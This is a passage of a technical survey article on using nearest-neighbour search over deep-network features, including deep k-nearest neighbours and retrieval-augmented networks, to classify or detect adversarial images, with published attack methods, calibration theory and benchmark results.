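# Nearest-neighbour search in deep feature space as an adversarial defence and detector

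## Adversarial examples, feature vectors and nearest-neighbour search

Nearest-neighbour search in deep feature space is a way to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. The defence stores known images. It runs each new input through a neural network, takes the feature vector (the list of numbers that one layer produces), and finds the stored images with the closest feature vectors. It uses these neighbours to help classify the input, replace it or flag it as suspicious.

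### How attackers construct adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term and posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Treat an image as a vector x of pixel values between 0 and 1, and write f(x) for the label that the network assigns to it. The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change r that produces it:

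minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1.

For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a hard-to-see change that fooled the network. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker build an adversarial example on one network and use it against another.

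Experiments in this field mostly use a few public datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View), GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). MNIST is the easiest, and success on it is weak evidence of success elsewhere. MNIST results do, however, show that adversarial examples have little in common with ordinary noise. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when random noise had made them hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

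Later work often turns the problem around. The attacker accepts a perturbation budget ε, the largest change permitted, and looks for the most damaging change δ within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from y and which the network is trained to minimise. The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it can stay small when many pixels change a little. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change. Sizes in the two norms are not comparable. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.2 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 but an ℓ2 size of 5.6.

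The size of a perturbation budget also depends on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measure pixels from 0 to 1, while other authors use 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 on their scale is about 0.063 on Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner also concede that no such norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

Four attacks recur in the literature, and all of them use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this gradient efficiently.

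- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from the observation that networks behave in a largely linear way, so that thousands of tiny pixel changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.
- **BIM**, the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step with a small step size and after each one clips the pixels back into the budget. On ImageNet it produced finer perturbations than FGSM and, at small and moderate budgets, fooled the classifier more often.
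- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, is the same iteration run from random starting points inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjecture from this that no attack using gradients alone will do much better.
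- **Carlini-Wagner** (C&W) returns to the search for the smallest change. Its ℓ2 version minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · L′(x + δ), where L′ is a term that falls as the network moves towards the wrong label and c sets the balance between the two aims.

C&W is slower than FGSM and usually stronger. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes C&W as the more demanding benchmark.

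The most direct countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST and reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the developer chooses the network's weights to minimise the average loss when an attacker picks the δ within the budget that maximises the loss on each image. With PGD as the attacker, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

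### From pixels to feature vectors

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is called the input's representation, or feature vector, at that layer. These vectors lie in the layer's feature space. An image has one representation for each layer, and these representations can be large. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) studies networks whose first layers have tens of thousands of activations.

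Pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value but leaves the scene the same, while blurring it changes its look a great deal but moves it only a small ℓ2 distance. Distances between late-layer feature vectors are a better guide because of how classifiers are trained. Early layers typically respond to simple shapes and colours, and later ones to combinations of these. The final step of a classifier is usually a linear function, which can separate the classes only if the earlier layers have already moved images of the same class to the same side. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images scoring highest along random directions in feature space had as much in common as those that most activated any single unit. The information is therefore in the vector as a whole, which makes comparing whole vectors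 a sensible way to compare images.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested how well distances between deep features match human judgements of similarity. They showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. Pixel ℓ2 distance agreed with the answers 63.2% of the time, and feature distances from three networks trained on ImageNet agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. Because people do not always agree with one another, the ceiling was 73.9%, and deep features closed about a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and that ceiling. Networks with random weights gained little over pixel distance, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from training. Zhang and colleagues pooled distances over several layers and used patches of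 only 64 by 64 pixels, so their result supports deep features in general more than the last layers in particular.

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that feature distance cannot faithfully match perceived distance if two images that look identical can end up in different classes. This is a problem for neighbour-based defences because small pixel changes can distort the feature space in which they measure similarity. Much of the later dispute is over the empirical question of how badly such changes distort it, and at which layers.

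### Finding the neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbours rule (kNN) is one of the simplest classifiers. It stores N labelled examples. For a new input, it computes the distance to each example, keeps the k closest and predicts their most common label. The rule has no weights to train, and adding an example means storing one more vector.

Two distances dominate. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors a and b. Cosine similarity, from which cosine distance derives, is the cosine of the angle between them and ignores their lengths. For vectors of length one the two are tied together by

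‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

so the closest vector by one measure is also the closest by the other. Defences that first scale all their vectors to unit length can use either and get the same neighbours.

Comparing an input with all N stored vectors takes time proportional to N, and shortcuts that guarantee the exact answer are no faster in high dimensions, according to *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). Large systems therefore accept approximate answers and measure their quality by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search returns.

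Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) is one way to approximate nearest-neighbour search. It assigns each vector to a bucket using a random function that is more likely to put nearby vectors in the same bucket than distant ones. At search time it examines only the vectors that share a bucket with the input. In the version from *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, 2015), the function randomly rotates a unit vector and records the nearest coordinate axis, positive or negative. A single random rotation makes many mistakes, so the method combines several and also searches neighbouring buckets. On collections of 100,000 to 100 million points, it ran up to 700 times faster than a full scan. Papernot and McDaniel use this method for their lookups.

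Faiss, an open-source search library from Meta, uses other methods. Its inverted-file index sorts the stored vectors into K clusters in advance, compares the input with the K cluster centres, and then searches only the P nearest clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, this takes K + P·N/K distance computations. For a million vectors in 1,000 clusters, of which ten are searched, that is 11,000 computations instead of a million. A second type of index links each vector to others in a graph and follows the links towards the input. Douze and colleagues report that partitions fitted to the data clearly outperform random ones, which counts against LSH as a general choice. With these methods, a defence can search a database of many millions of images, though it will occasionally miss a neighbour.

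### What a defence promises, and what its attacker knows

A defence can try to classify an attacked image correctly, which is measured by accuracy under attack, or it can act as a detector and reject the image. Papernot and McDaniel rely more on detection. Their method gives each prediction a credibility score, and a low score marks the input as ambiguous or adversarial. Detection seems easier because it doesn't require recovering the correct label, but a detector can also reject normal inputs. Since a detector that rejected everything would catch every attack, its detection rate is only meaningful alongside its false positive rate, the share of normal inputs it rejects. Designers set the rejection threshold using a calibration set, labelled data held out from training that shows which scores are normal. The attacker then has to cause a misclassification and pass the check with the same image.

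Every such measurement also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. For a neighbour-based defence, this includes the stored examples, k, the distance measure and the calibration set. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) points out that the stored examples play roughly the same role as the weights in a network. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and, as defined in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), can only observe the model's outputs.

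A gray-box attacker knows some parts of the system but not others. The terms are used loosely. Mądry and colleagues use "black box" for an attacker who knows the rough architecture and the training data, though "gray box" would be a better name. With neighbour-based defences, the attacker may not have the defence database, which is the collection of images that the defence searches, so it is important to check exactly what the attacker lacked in each experiment. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. An attacker who knows all about a defence but only runs PGD on the underlying network makes no use of that knowledge, so the attack is not adaptive.

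Adaptive attacks on a nearest-neighbour vote are difficult because the vote has no useful gradient. Suppose an image's five nearest neighbours are three cats and two dogs. A tiny change to one pixel shifts all the distances slightly, but the same five images remain the closest and the vote stays three to two, so the gradient is zero. If the pixel keeps changing until a sixth image, a dog, replaces one of the cats among the five nearest, the vote jumps from cat to dog, and at that point the gradient is undefined. Sitawarin and Wagner note that the function deciding whether an example gets a vote has zero gradient wherever the gradient exists. FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W all need a gradient to follow, so none of them can run on the vote directly. The distances that determine the vote, however, do vary smoothly with the pixels.

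Researchers have reached five conclusions about whether and how neighbours can help. Papernot and McDaniel hold that a prediction deserves trust when nearby training examples support it at every layer, and they built deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) on that principle. A second group searches a very large database of real photographs and classifies those that resemble the input instead of the input itself. They hypothesise that natural images occupy a thin region of pixel space and that an attack pushes an image out of it. A third group leaves classification to the network and feeds statistics about the neighbours to a detector. A fourth trains the network to shape the feature space so that an input's neighbours indicate its class more reliably. Sceptics reply that an attacker who can steer a network's output can also steer its representations, and so can choose the neighbours.

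## The case for checking a prediction against neighbours at every layer

An attacked picture of a panda still looks like a panda, so in a network's early layers, which have changed the input little, its representation should lie close to those of other pandas. If the network outputs "school bus", the representation must lie close to those of school buses by the last layer. The representation of an ordinary panda picture stays close to those of other pandas at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel based DkNN on this difference. It looks up the input's neighbours at every layer, and a change in their labels between the early and late layers should expose the attack.

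Papernot and McDaniel treat the image itself as the first representation, which belongs to the correct class by definition. If the output is wrong, some layer must have moved the representation from the correct class to the wrong one. If this shift happens in the last layer, the neighbours in all the earlier layers still favour the correct label, but if it happens in the first, hardly any neighbours disagree with the wrong output. The defence therefore depends on the shift happening late. Papernot and McDaniel expect this because the first layers respond to simple features, and they think an attacker cannot make these match another class without visibly changing what the image shows. An attacker who must match the training data at every layer also cannot rely on later layers to magnify a tiny change, as attacks usually do.

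DkNN is meant to replace the softmax as a measure of a classifier's certainty. The softmax, the final function in most classifiers, converts the scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one, and people commonly read the largest as the network's confidence. This happens whatever the input, so an image unlike anything in the training data still receives a full set of probabilities. Networks also often give the wrong label on an adversarial example a higher probability than they give the correct label on an ordinary image. And when two labels receive equal probabilities, the softmax cannot show whether the image is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data.

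### How DkNN works

DkNN starts from a network trained in the usual way and does not change its weights. It first runs every training image through the network and stores each layer's output along with the image's label. A new input x then goes through six steps.

1. The network processes x, and DkNN records the representation at each of its l layers.
2. At each layer λ, DkNN finds the k training images whose representations at that layer have the highest cosine similarity to that of x.
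3. It collects the labels of these k neighbours in a multiset Ω_λ, a collection in which repeated labels count separately.
4. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of x with j:

   α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|.

5. It compares the count with a set A of calibration scores. These are the nonconformity scores of the images in the calibration set, each computed with the image's true label. The empirical p-value of label j is the share of calibration images that fit their own label no better than x fits j:

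   p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|.

6. It predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

The two final scores are confidence, which falls when another label also has good support in the training data, and credibility, which falls when even the best label has less support than normal.

Since x has l × k neighbours, α(x, j) is l × k minus the number of neighbours with label j. The label with the lowest nonconformity is therefore the most common one among all the neighbours, and apart from ties, this is the label DkNN predicts. Calibration measures how unusual such a vote is, without changing it. Every layer has the same weight in the vote, and the network's own output label has no special role. DkNN can therefore predict a different label from the network it is built on, and much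 of its accuracy under attack comes from these cases.

The calibration images must not come from the training set. A training image would be its own nearest neighbour at every layer, and training has fitted the network's weights to it, so its score would be too good to serve as a standard for new inputs.

Storing activations from every layer takes a lot of memory. In Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network, the first layer has 12,544 activations per image, so storing them for 60,000 training images at four bytes per activation takes about 3 gigabytes. Modern networks are far larger. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) adapts a related method to language models and searches only one layer, partly because searching many takes more resources. This saves memory but gives up the comparison between layers, which the case for the method as a defence against attacks depends on.

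### A worked example

This example uses a four-layer network with k = 5 neighbours per layer, so each input has 20 neighbours. The ten calibration images have nonconformity scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 9. The table shows an ordinary image of a panda and one that an attacker has altered so that the network outputs "school bus".

| | Ordinary panda | Attacked panda |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 neighbours | 4 pandas, 1 bus | 5 pandas |
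| Layer 2 neighbours | 5 pandas | 4 pandas, 1 bus |
| Layer 3 neighbours | 5 pandas | 2 pandas, 3 buses |
| Layer 4 neighbours | 5 pandas | 1 panda, 4 buses |
| Nonconformity with "panda" | 1 | 8 |
| Nonconformity with "bus" | 19 | 12 |
| p-value of "panda" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| p-value of "bus" | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | panda | panda |
| Credibility | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1 |

For the ordinary panda, 19 of the 20 neighbours are pandas and one is not, so its score is 1. Seven of the ten calibration scores are 1 or higher, which gives a credibility of 0.7. For the attacked panda, 12 neighbours are pandas and 8 are not, so its score is 8. Only one calibration image scored 8 or higher, so credibility drops to 0.1. DkNN still predicts "panda" because the panda neighbours from the early layers outnumber the non-panda neighbours from the late ones.

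Confidence is 1 in both cases. No calibration image scored as high as 12, so the p-value of "bus" is zero at both 12 and 19. The rival label therefore seems to be ruled out, even though 8 of the attacked panda's 20 neighbours are buses. Papernot and McDaniel also measured high confidence on a large majority of their inputs, and they rely mainly on credibility.

If the attacker had moved a few more neighbours, so that the split was 8 pandas to 12 buses, DkNN would output "bus", again with credibility 0.1. Low credibility therefore indicates that the vote is unusual, but not which label is right. It also doesn't prove an attack, since the calibration image that scored 9 was an ordinary image.

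### What the calibration guarantees

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to the output of any classifier. The original version required training a separate model for every test input, according to *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025). Papernot and McDaniel use the later inductive version, which trains the network once and relies on the calibration set.

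Conformal prediction normally outputs a set of labels. The user picks an error rate ε, and the set contains every label whose p-value exceeds ε. If the test input and the calibration images are exchangeable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Inputs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as when they are drawn independently from the same source.

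The proof starts with the n calibration scores and the test input's score for its true label. Under exchangeability, the test input's score is equally likely to have any rank among these n + 1 scores (ties only make the result more cautious). The chance that it is among the highest 5% is therefore at most 5%, and the set with ε = 0.05 leaves out the true label only in that case. The sets are valid even if the network is inaccurate or the nonconformity score is bad, but a bad score will make them large.

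The guarantee is exact only if the p-value counts the test input as one of the n + 1 examples. Vellore and Jha therefore add one to both the numerator and the denominator, but Papernot and McDaniel do not. With ten calibration images, the correction would raise the attacked panda's credibility from 0.10 to 0.18. With 750, the smallest number Papernot and McDaniel used, it changes a p-value by little more than 0.001.

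In DkNN, credibility is never lower than the p-value of the true label. A defender who rejects inputs with a credibility of 0.1 or less can therefore expect to reject at most about 10% of ordinary inputs.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so coverage can be lower with a particular calibration set. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85%. With 750 calibration images, the typical deviation is only about one percentage point. Uneven coverage between classes can be much more serious. Vellore and Jha calibrated a small language model on a set of yes-or-no questions, and the coverage looked valid overall. But the model had answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", and coverage for that class was poor. Calibrating each class separately narrowed the gap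 but did not close it. DkNN pools the calibration scores of all classes, so it could have the same problem.

On ordinary images, DkNN's prediction sets usually contain the true label. *DANCE* (2026) proposes a newer conformal method based on neighbours and uses DkNN as a baseline. On pet photographs in 37 classes, DkNN's sets contained the true label 97.0% of the time and held 1.37 labels on average, while the new method's sets contained it 96.3% of the time and held 1.09.

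The guarantee does not cover an attacked image, because the image is not exchangeable with the calibration images. The attacker chooses the perturbation after the network is trained, and chooses it for its effect on the network. The true label's nonconformity score is then no longer guaranteed to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and the attacker may be able to make it the highest. The theorem also does not prevent the attacker from giving a wrong label a low nonconformity score, and therefore high credibility. Only experiments can support the claim that attacked images receive low credibility.

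Later researchers have extended the guarantee to attacked inputs, though usually with larger prediction sets. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains the reasoning that most of these methods share. The ordinary set contains the true label of the clean input with probability 1 − ε. Given a bound on how far any perturbation within the budget can shift the score, one can widen the set by that amount, so that the set for the attacked input contains every label in the ordinary set for the clean one. According to the survey in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), the existing methods all keep the representation fixed and bound how far an attacker can shift the score distribution. DkNN has no such bound. Its nonconformity score is a count, and if a small perturbation could replace all k neighbours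 at each of the l layers, it could change the count by as much as l × k.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks the calibration images as well. It proves that a stronger attack during calibration never makes the resulting sets less likely to contain the true label. But a method that aims for coverage has to treat attacked inputs as normal, which would defeat the purpose of DkNN, since it needs them to stand out. If the ten calibration scores in the example came from attacked images and clustered around 8, the attacked panda would look normal and its credibility would be high.

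### Results on ordinary and unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, using small networks with three convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected layers. They used a parameter search to choose k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 images for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB, which has more classes. They took the calibration images from the test sets and left them out of the evaluation. DkNN finds 75 neighbours at each layer, so an MNIST or SVHN input has 300 neighbours across four layers and a GTSRB input has 375 across five.

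Replacing the network's output with the neighbours' vote barely changed accuracy on clean images, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. The classes in these datasets are already well separated, so the result may not carry over to harder datasets.

They then tried four sets of images that the networks had no basis for classifying. NotMNIST contains letters from A to J in the same format as MNIST's digits, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in the same format as SVHN's house numbers. The other two sets were the MNIST and SVHN test images rotated by 45 degrees.

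| Network | Unfamiliar images | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower than the softmax probability in every row, as it should be, but the two columns are on different scales. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability cannot fall below 10%, while credibility can fall to zero. On ordinary test images the largest softmax probability was almost always above 80%, so an average of 33% on letters is also a steep drop. Credibility is also lower on normal inputs, because it is a rank among calibration scores and spreads over much of the range from 0 to 1, as Papernot and McDaniel saw on SVHN. The averages show that DkNN responds to unfamiliar images. How much better it separates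 them from familiar ones depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which cannot be determined from averages.

The same difference in scale affects their reliability diagrams, which sort predictions by score and plot the accuracy of each group. They write that accuracy should rise in step with the score if a measure is well calibrated. On clean images, the softmax came closer to this than credibility did. This is not really a fault in DkNN, because a credibility of 0.3 means that 30% of calibration images fitted their labels no better than this input fits its predicted label. If the classifier is good, nearly all predictions with that score may still be correct.

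### Results against attacks unaware of DkNN

For the main security test, Papernot and McDaniel generated adversarial examples against the underlying network with FGSM, BIM and the ℓ2 version of Carlini-Wagner, then ran DkNN on the same images. The table gives accuracy on these images.

| Dataset | Attack | ε (ℓ∞) | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
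| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | none set | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | none set | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | none set | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN improves on the network in all nine rows. Against BIM, DkNN is still wrong more than four times out of five, even though no one designed these images to fool it. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge the high error rate and put more weight on credibility, which was below 0.5 for most of the attacked images. The softmax, by contrast, often gave the wrong label more than 90% confidence under FGSM and BIM. Papernot and McDaniel also tried one adaptive attack on the first layer's representation, and report that when it succeeded, it often changed what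 the image showed.

On MNIST, the BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks both reduce the network's accuracy to 0.7%. But DkNN recovers the correct label for 94.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images and only 16.8% of the BIM images.

This is because the two attacks optimise different things. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that works. Its setting κ is the margin by which the wrong label's score must beat all the others, and Papernot and McDaniel set it to zero, so moving the image further once it has barely crossed the boundary does not improve the attack's objective. BIM maximises the loss within a fixed budget, and the loss keeps rising after the label has changed. On MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01, enough to cover the budget of 0.25 four times over, so it could carry the image well into the wrong class. An image that has only just crossed the boundary in the last layer still has mostly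 correct neighbours in the earlier layers, while one that has gone far past it is more likely to have wrong neighbours in several layers.

In their own measurements, Papernot and McDaniel similarly found that fewer of the 75 neighbours at each layer shared the network's wrong label under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under the other attacks. They suggest that BIM's images contain real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why those images transfer so well to other networks.

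Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found a similar pattern on much larger networks. They attacked a convolutional network (VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), both trained on CIFAR-100. With their settings, Carlini-Wagner gave the wrong label only slightly more probability than the correct one, while BIM and PGD produced confident errors. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen normal image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On VGG16, the plain softmax score reached 0.96 against Carlini-Wagner but only 0.51 against BIM. Their own score, which compares activity across 13 layers with the pattern typical of the predicted class, reached 0.90 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.78 against BIM. Using the inner layers therefore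 helped against BIM's confident errors but not against Carlini-Wagner, which the softmax score already detected well.

DkNN's high accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack is weak evidence of robustness, because it mostly reflects an attack that stops as soon as the underlying network is wrong. A larger confidence margin κ would have tested the neighbours more fairly, and an attacker can raise κ without knowing anything about DkNN.

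Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, tested DkNN only as a detector, again with attacks aimed only at the classifier. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, including CIFAR-10 and a six-class subset of ImageNet, and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. At ε = 8/255, DkNN's average F1 was 72.8 against FGSM, 86.4 against PGD, 80.7 against Carlini-Wagner and 78.7 against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags everything scores 66.7 if half the images are attacks. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in each experiment, which a defender who has not seen the attack cannot do. Scores rose to between 76.9 and 91.7 when they first trained small extra networks to separate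 the classes at each layer and ran DkNN on the result.

In their tests, DkNN detected PGD more easily than Carlini-Wagner, the reverse of the order in Papernot and McDaniel's table. Their tests measured detection, whereas the table reports accuracy. Credibility applies to the label DkNN predicts, not to the network's output. If a Carlini-Wagner image keeps most of its correct neighbours, DkNN therefore gives it the correct label with fairly high credibility, which counts as a correct prediction but also as a missed attack. This may account for the reversal, although differences in networks and settings could also contribute.

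### Where in the network the attack appears

Besides final accuracy, the theory predicts that the labels of an attacked image's neighbours change from layer to layer, and that normal images show no comparable change.

Papernot and McDaniel counted how many different labels appeared among the 75 neighbours at each layer. For clean images, the number was highest in the first layers and fell towards the last, as the network separated the classes. The number also fell for attacked images, but they had more labels in the lower layers than clean images did. An attacked image's neighbours in the early layers therefore have a mixture of labels rather than only its true class. Clean images also have some mixture there, so DkNN needs the calibration set to determine how much is abnormal.

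Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, traced the drift more directly. They averaged the feature vectors of each CIFAR-10 class at each layer, rather than storing every training image, and measured an input's cosine similarity to these class centres. Clean images moved steadily closer to their own centre from layer to layer. Attacked images moved away from it in the later layers and towards the centre of the wrong class. Sun and colleagues then flagged suspicious images and classified those by a vote of three middle layers. Under an attack at ε = 8/255, this raised accuracy from 4.9% to 44.2% on a ResNet-20 network and to 46.1% on a ResNet-18.

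That large recovery came from layers the network already had, and it supports the claim that information about the true class survives partway through the network. However, accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 83% and 80%, and adversarial training did better under attack, with 52.9% and 50.7%. Sun and colleagues chose the middle layers by how well each classified attacked images, and set the detection threshold using both clean and attacked images, so the method relied on more knowledge of the attack than a defender could count on having. The attack also targeted only the network's final output and was not designed to disturb the middle layers.

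Papernot and McDaniel describe the change as gradual, with each layer magnifying it a little more. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found it more abrupt. They compared clean images with altered versions, measuring how much the representation changed at each layer and by what factor that change grew from one layer to the next. They used harmless alterations to set a normal upper limit on the growth at each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacked images exceeded the limit at some step in 87.5% of cases, and harmlessly altered images in 3.6%. On average, a single step accounted for about 70% of an attacked image's growth summed over all steps.

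A sudden jump would help DkNN detect an attack if it came late, because every earlier layer would still have neighbours from the true class. If it came early, the later layers would agree on the wrong label. Yun and colleagues' detector uses no neighbour search. One part of it tries to reconstruct the middle layers from the last one and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. The inconsistency between layers that Papernot and McDaniel identified therefore seems to be real, at least for attacks not designed to hide it, but nearest neighbours are only one way to measure it.

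### Neighbours as explanations

Neighbours have an advantage over reconstruction errors because a person can look at them. Papernot and McDaniel chose nearest neighbours over other classifiers they could have fitted at each layer because neighbours tie each prediction to particular training images.

When DkNN gives a test image high credibility for a label other than the official one, the official label may be wrong. A search for such images in MNIST and SVHN found several with plainly wrong labels, such as a 4 labelled as a 9 and a 5 labelled as a 1. Others were ambiguous, including a digit that the writer seems to have corrected from a 5 to a 0. The same search found no mislabelled traffic signs in GTSRB.

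Their other example is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used ImageNet network classifies as "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited the image as evidence of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images within the predicted class. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, and many of the images included a ball of similar colour in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players dressed in white against green backgrounds with a hand raised, much like Obama in the cropped photograph. They conclude that the ball contributed to the original prediction, but they do not rule out that skin colour did too.

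The cropping is stronger evidence for that conclusion than the neighbours are. The search covered only the predicted class, so it could return only basketball players and could not show whether images from another class lay closer. Removing the ball tested an idea that the neighbours had only suggested. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) combines removal with neighbours for text classifiers by leaving out one word at a time and measuring the effect on DkNN's conformity score. It uses this score because the network's own confidence is too often high to be reliable.

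Vellore and Jha are also careful about what neighbours can explain, describing them as a check on whether a prediction is plausible and not as a causal account of how the model reached it. In one failure they report, a language model could not choose between "true" and "false". Credibility was 0.379, and the nearest examples of both classes were almost equally far away, at distances of 0.16 to 0.17. A user can see from this that the model has no good precedent for the question, and can pass the question to an expert.

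## The case for classifying similar real images in place of the input

DkNN depends on the early layers still representing an attacked image correctly. Another approach searches a collection of real photographs for those that most resemble the input, then uses them in place of the input to determine the class. In the purest version, the attacker's pixel changes can affect the answer only by changing which photographs the search returns.

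### The image-manifold hypothesis

A typical ImageNet classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is a list of 150,528 numbers. Choosing those numbers at random almost always produces an image that looks like television static, so the images a camera could produce fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

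Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, hypothesise that adversarial perturbations move an image off the manifold of real images, to a point that no physical process could have produced. Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, explain that this would fool a network because its training includes no off-manifold images, so nothing constrains its output on them. The remedy is to project the image back onto the manifold, replacing it with the nearest point there, and classify that point.

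No one knows the exact shape of the manifold, so some earlier defences trained a generative model to approximate it. Zhao and Cho, and Dubey and colleagues, instead use a large sample of real images and treat the input's nearest neighbours in the sample as its projection onto the manifold. They measure distance in feature space, so the perturbation can also affect the search.

There are two objections to the hypothesis itself. First, a camera can produce adversarial images. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that many of the photographs still fooled the classifier. Second, some adversarial examples may lie on the manifold, where projection would leave them unchanged. Zhao and Cho take this possibility seriously because of an earlier experiment with artificial data, in which the two classes were points on two separate spheres.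 The manifold was therefore known exactly, and the classifier still made errors on it.

### Zhao and Cho's retrieval-augmented network

Zhao and Cho's network classifies a blend of the neighbours' feature vectors. It handles an input x in five steps.

1. A fixed, pretrained network φ′ computes the features of x, and the search returns the K stored images x′₁, …, x′_K with the closest features. K is 5 or 10.
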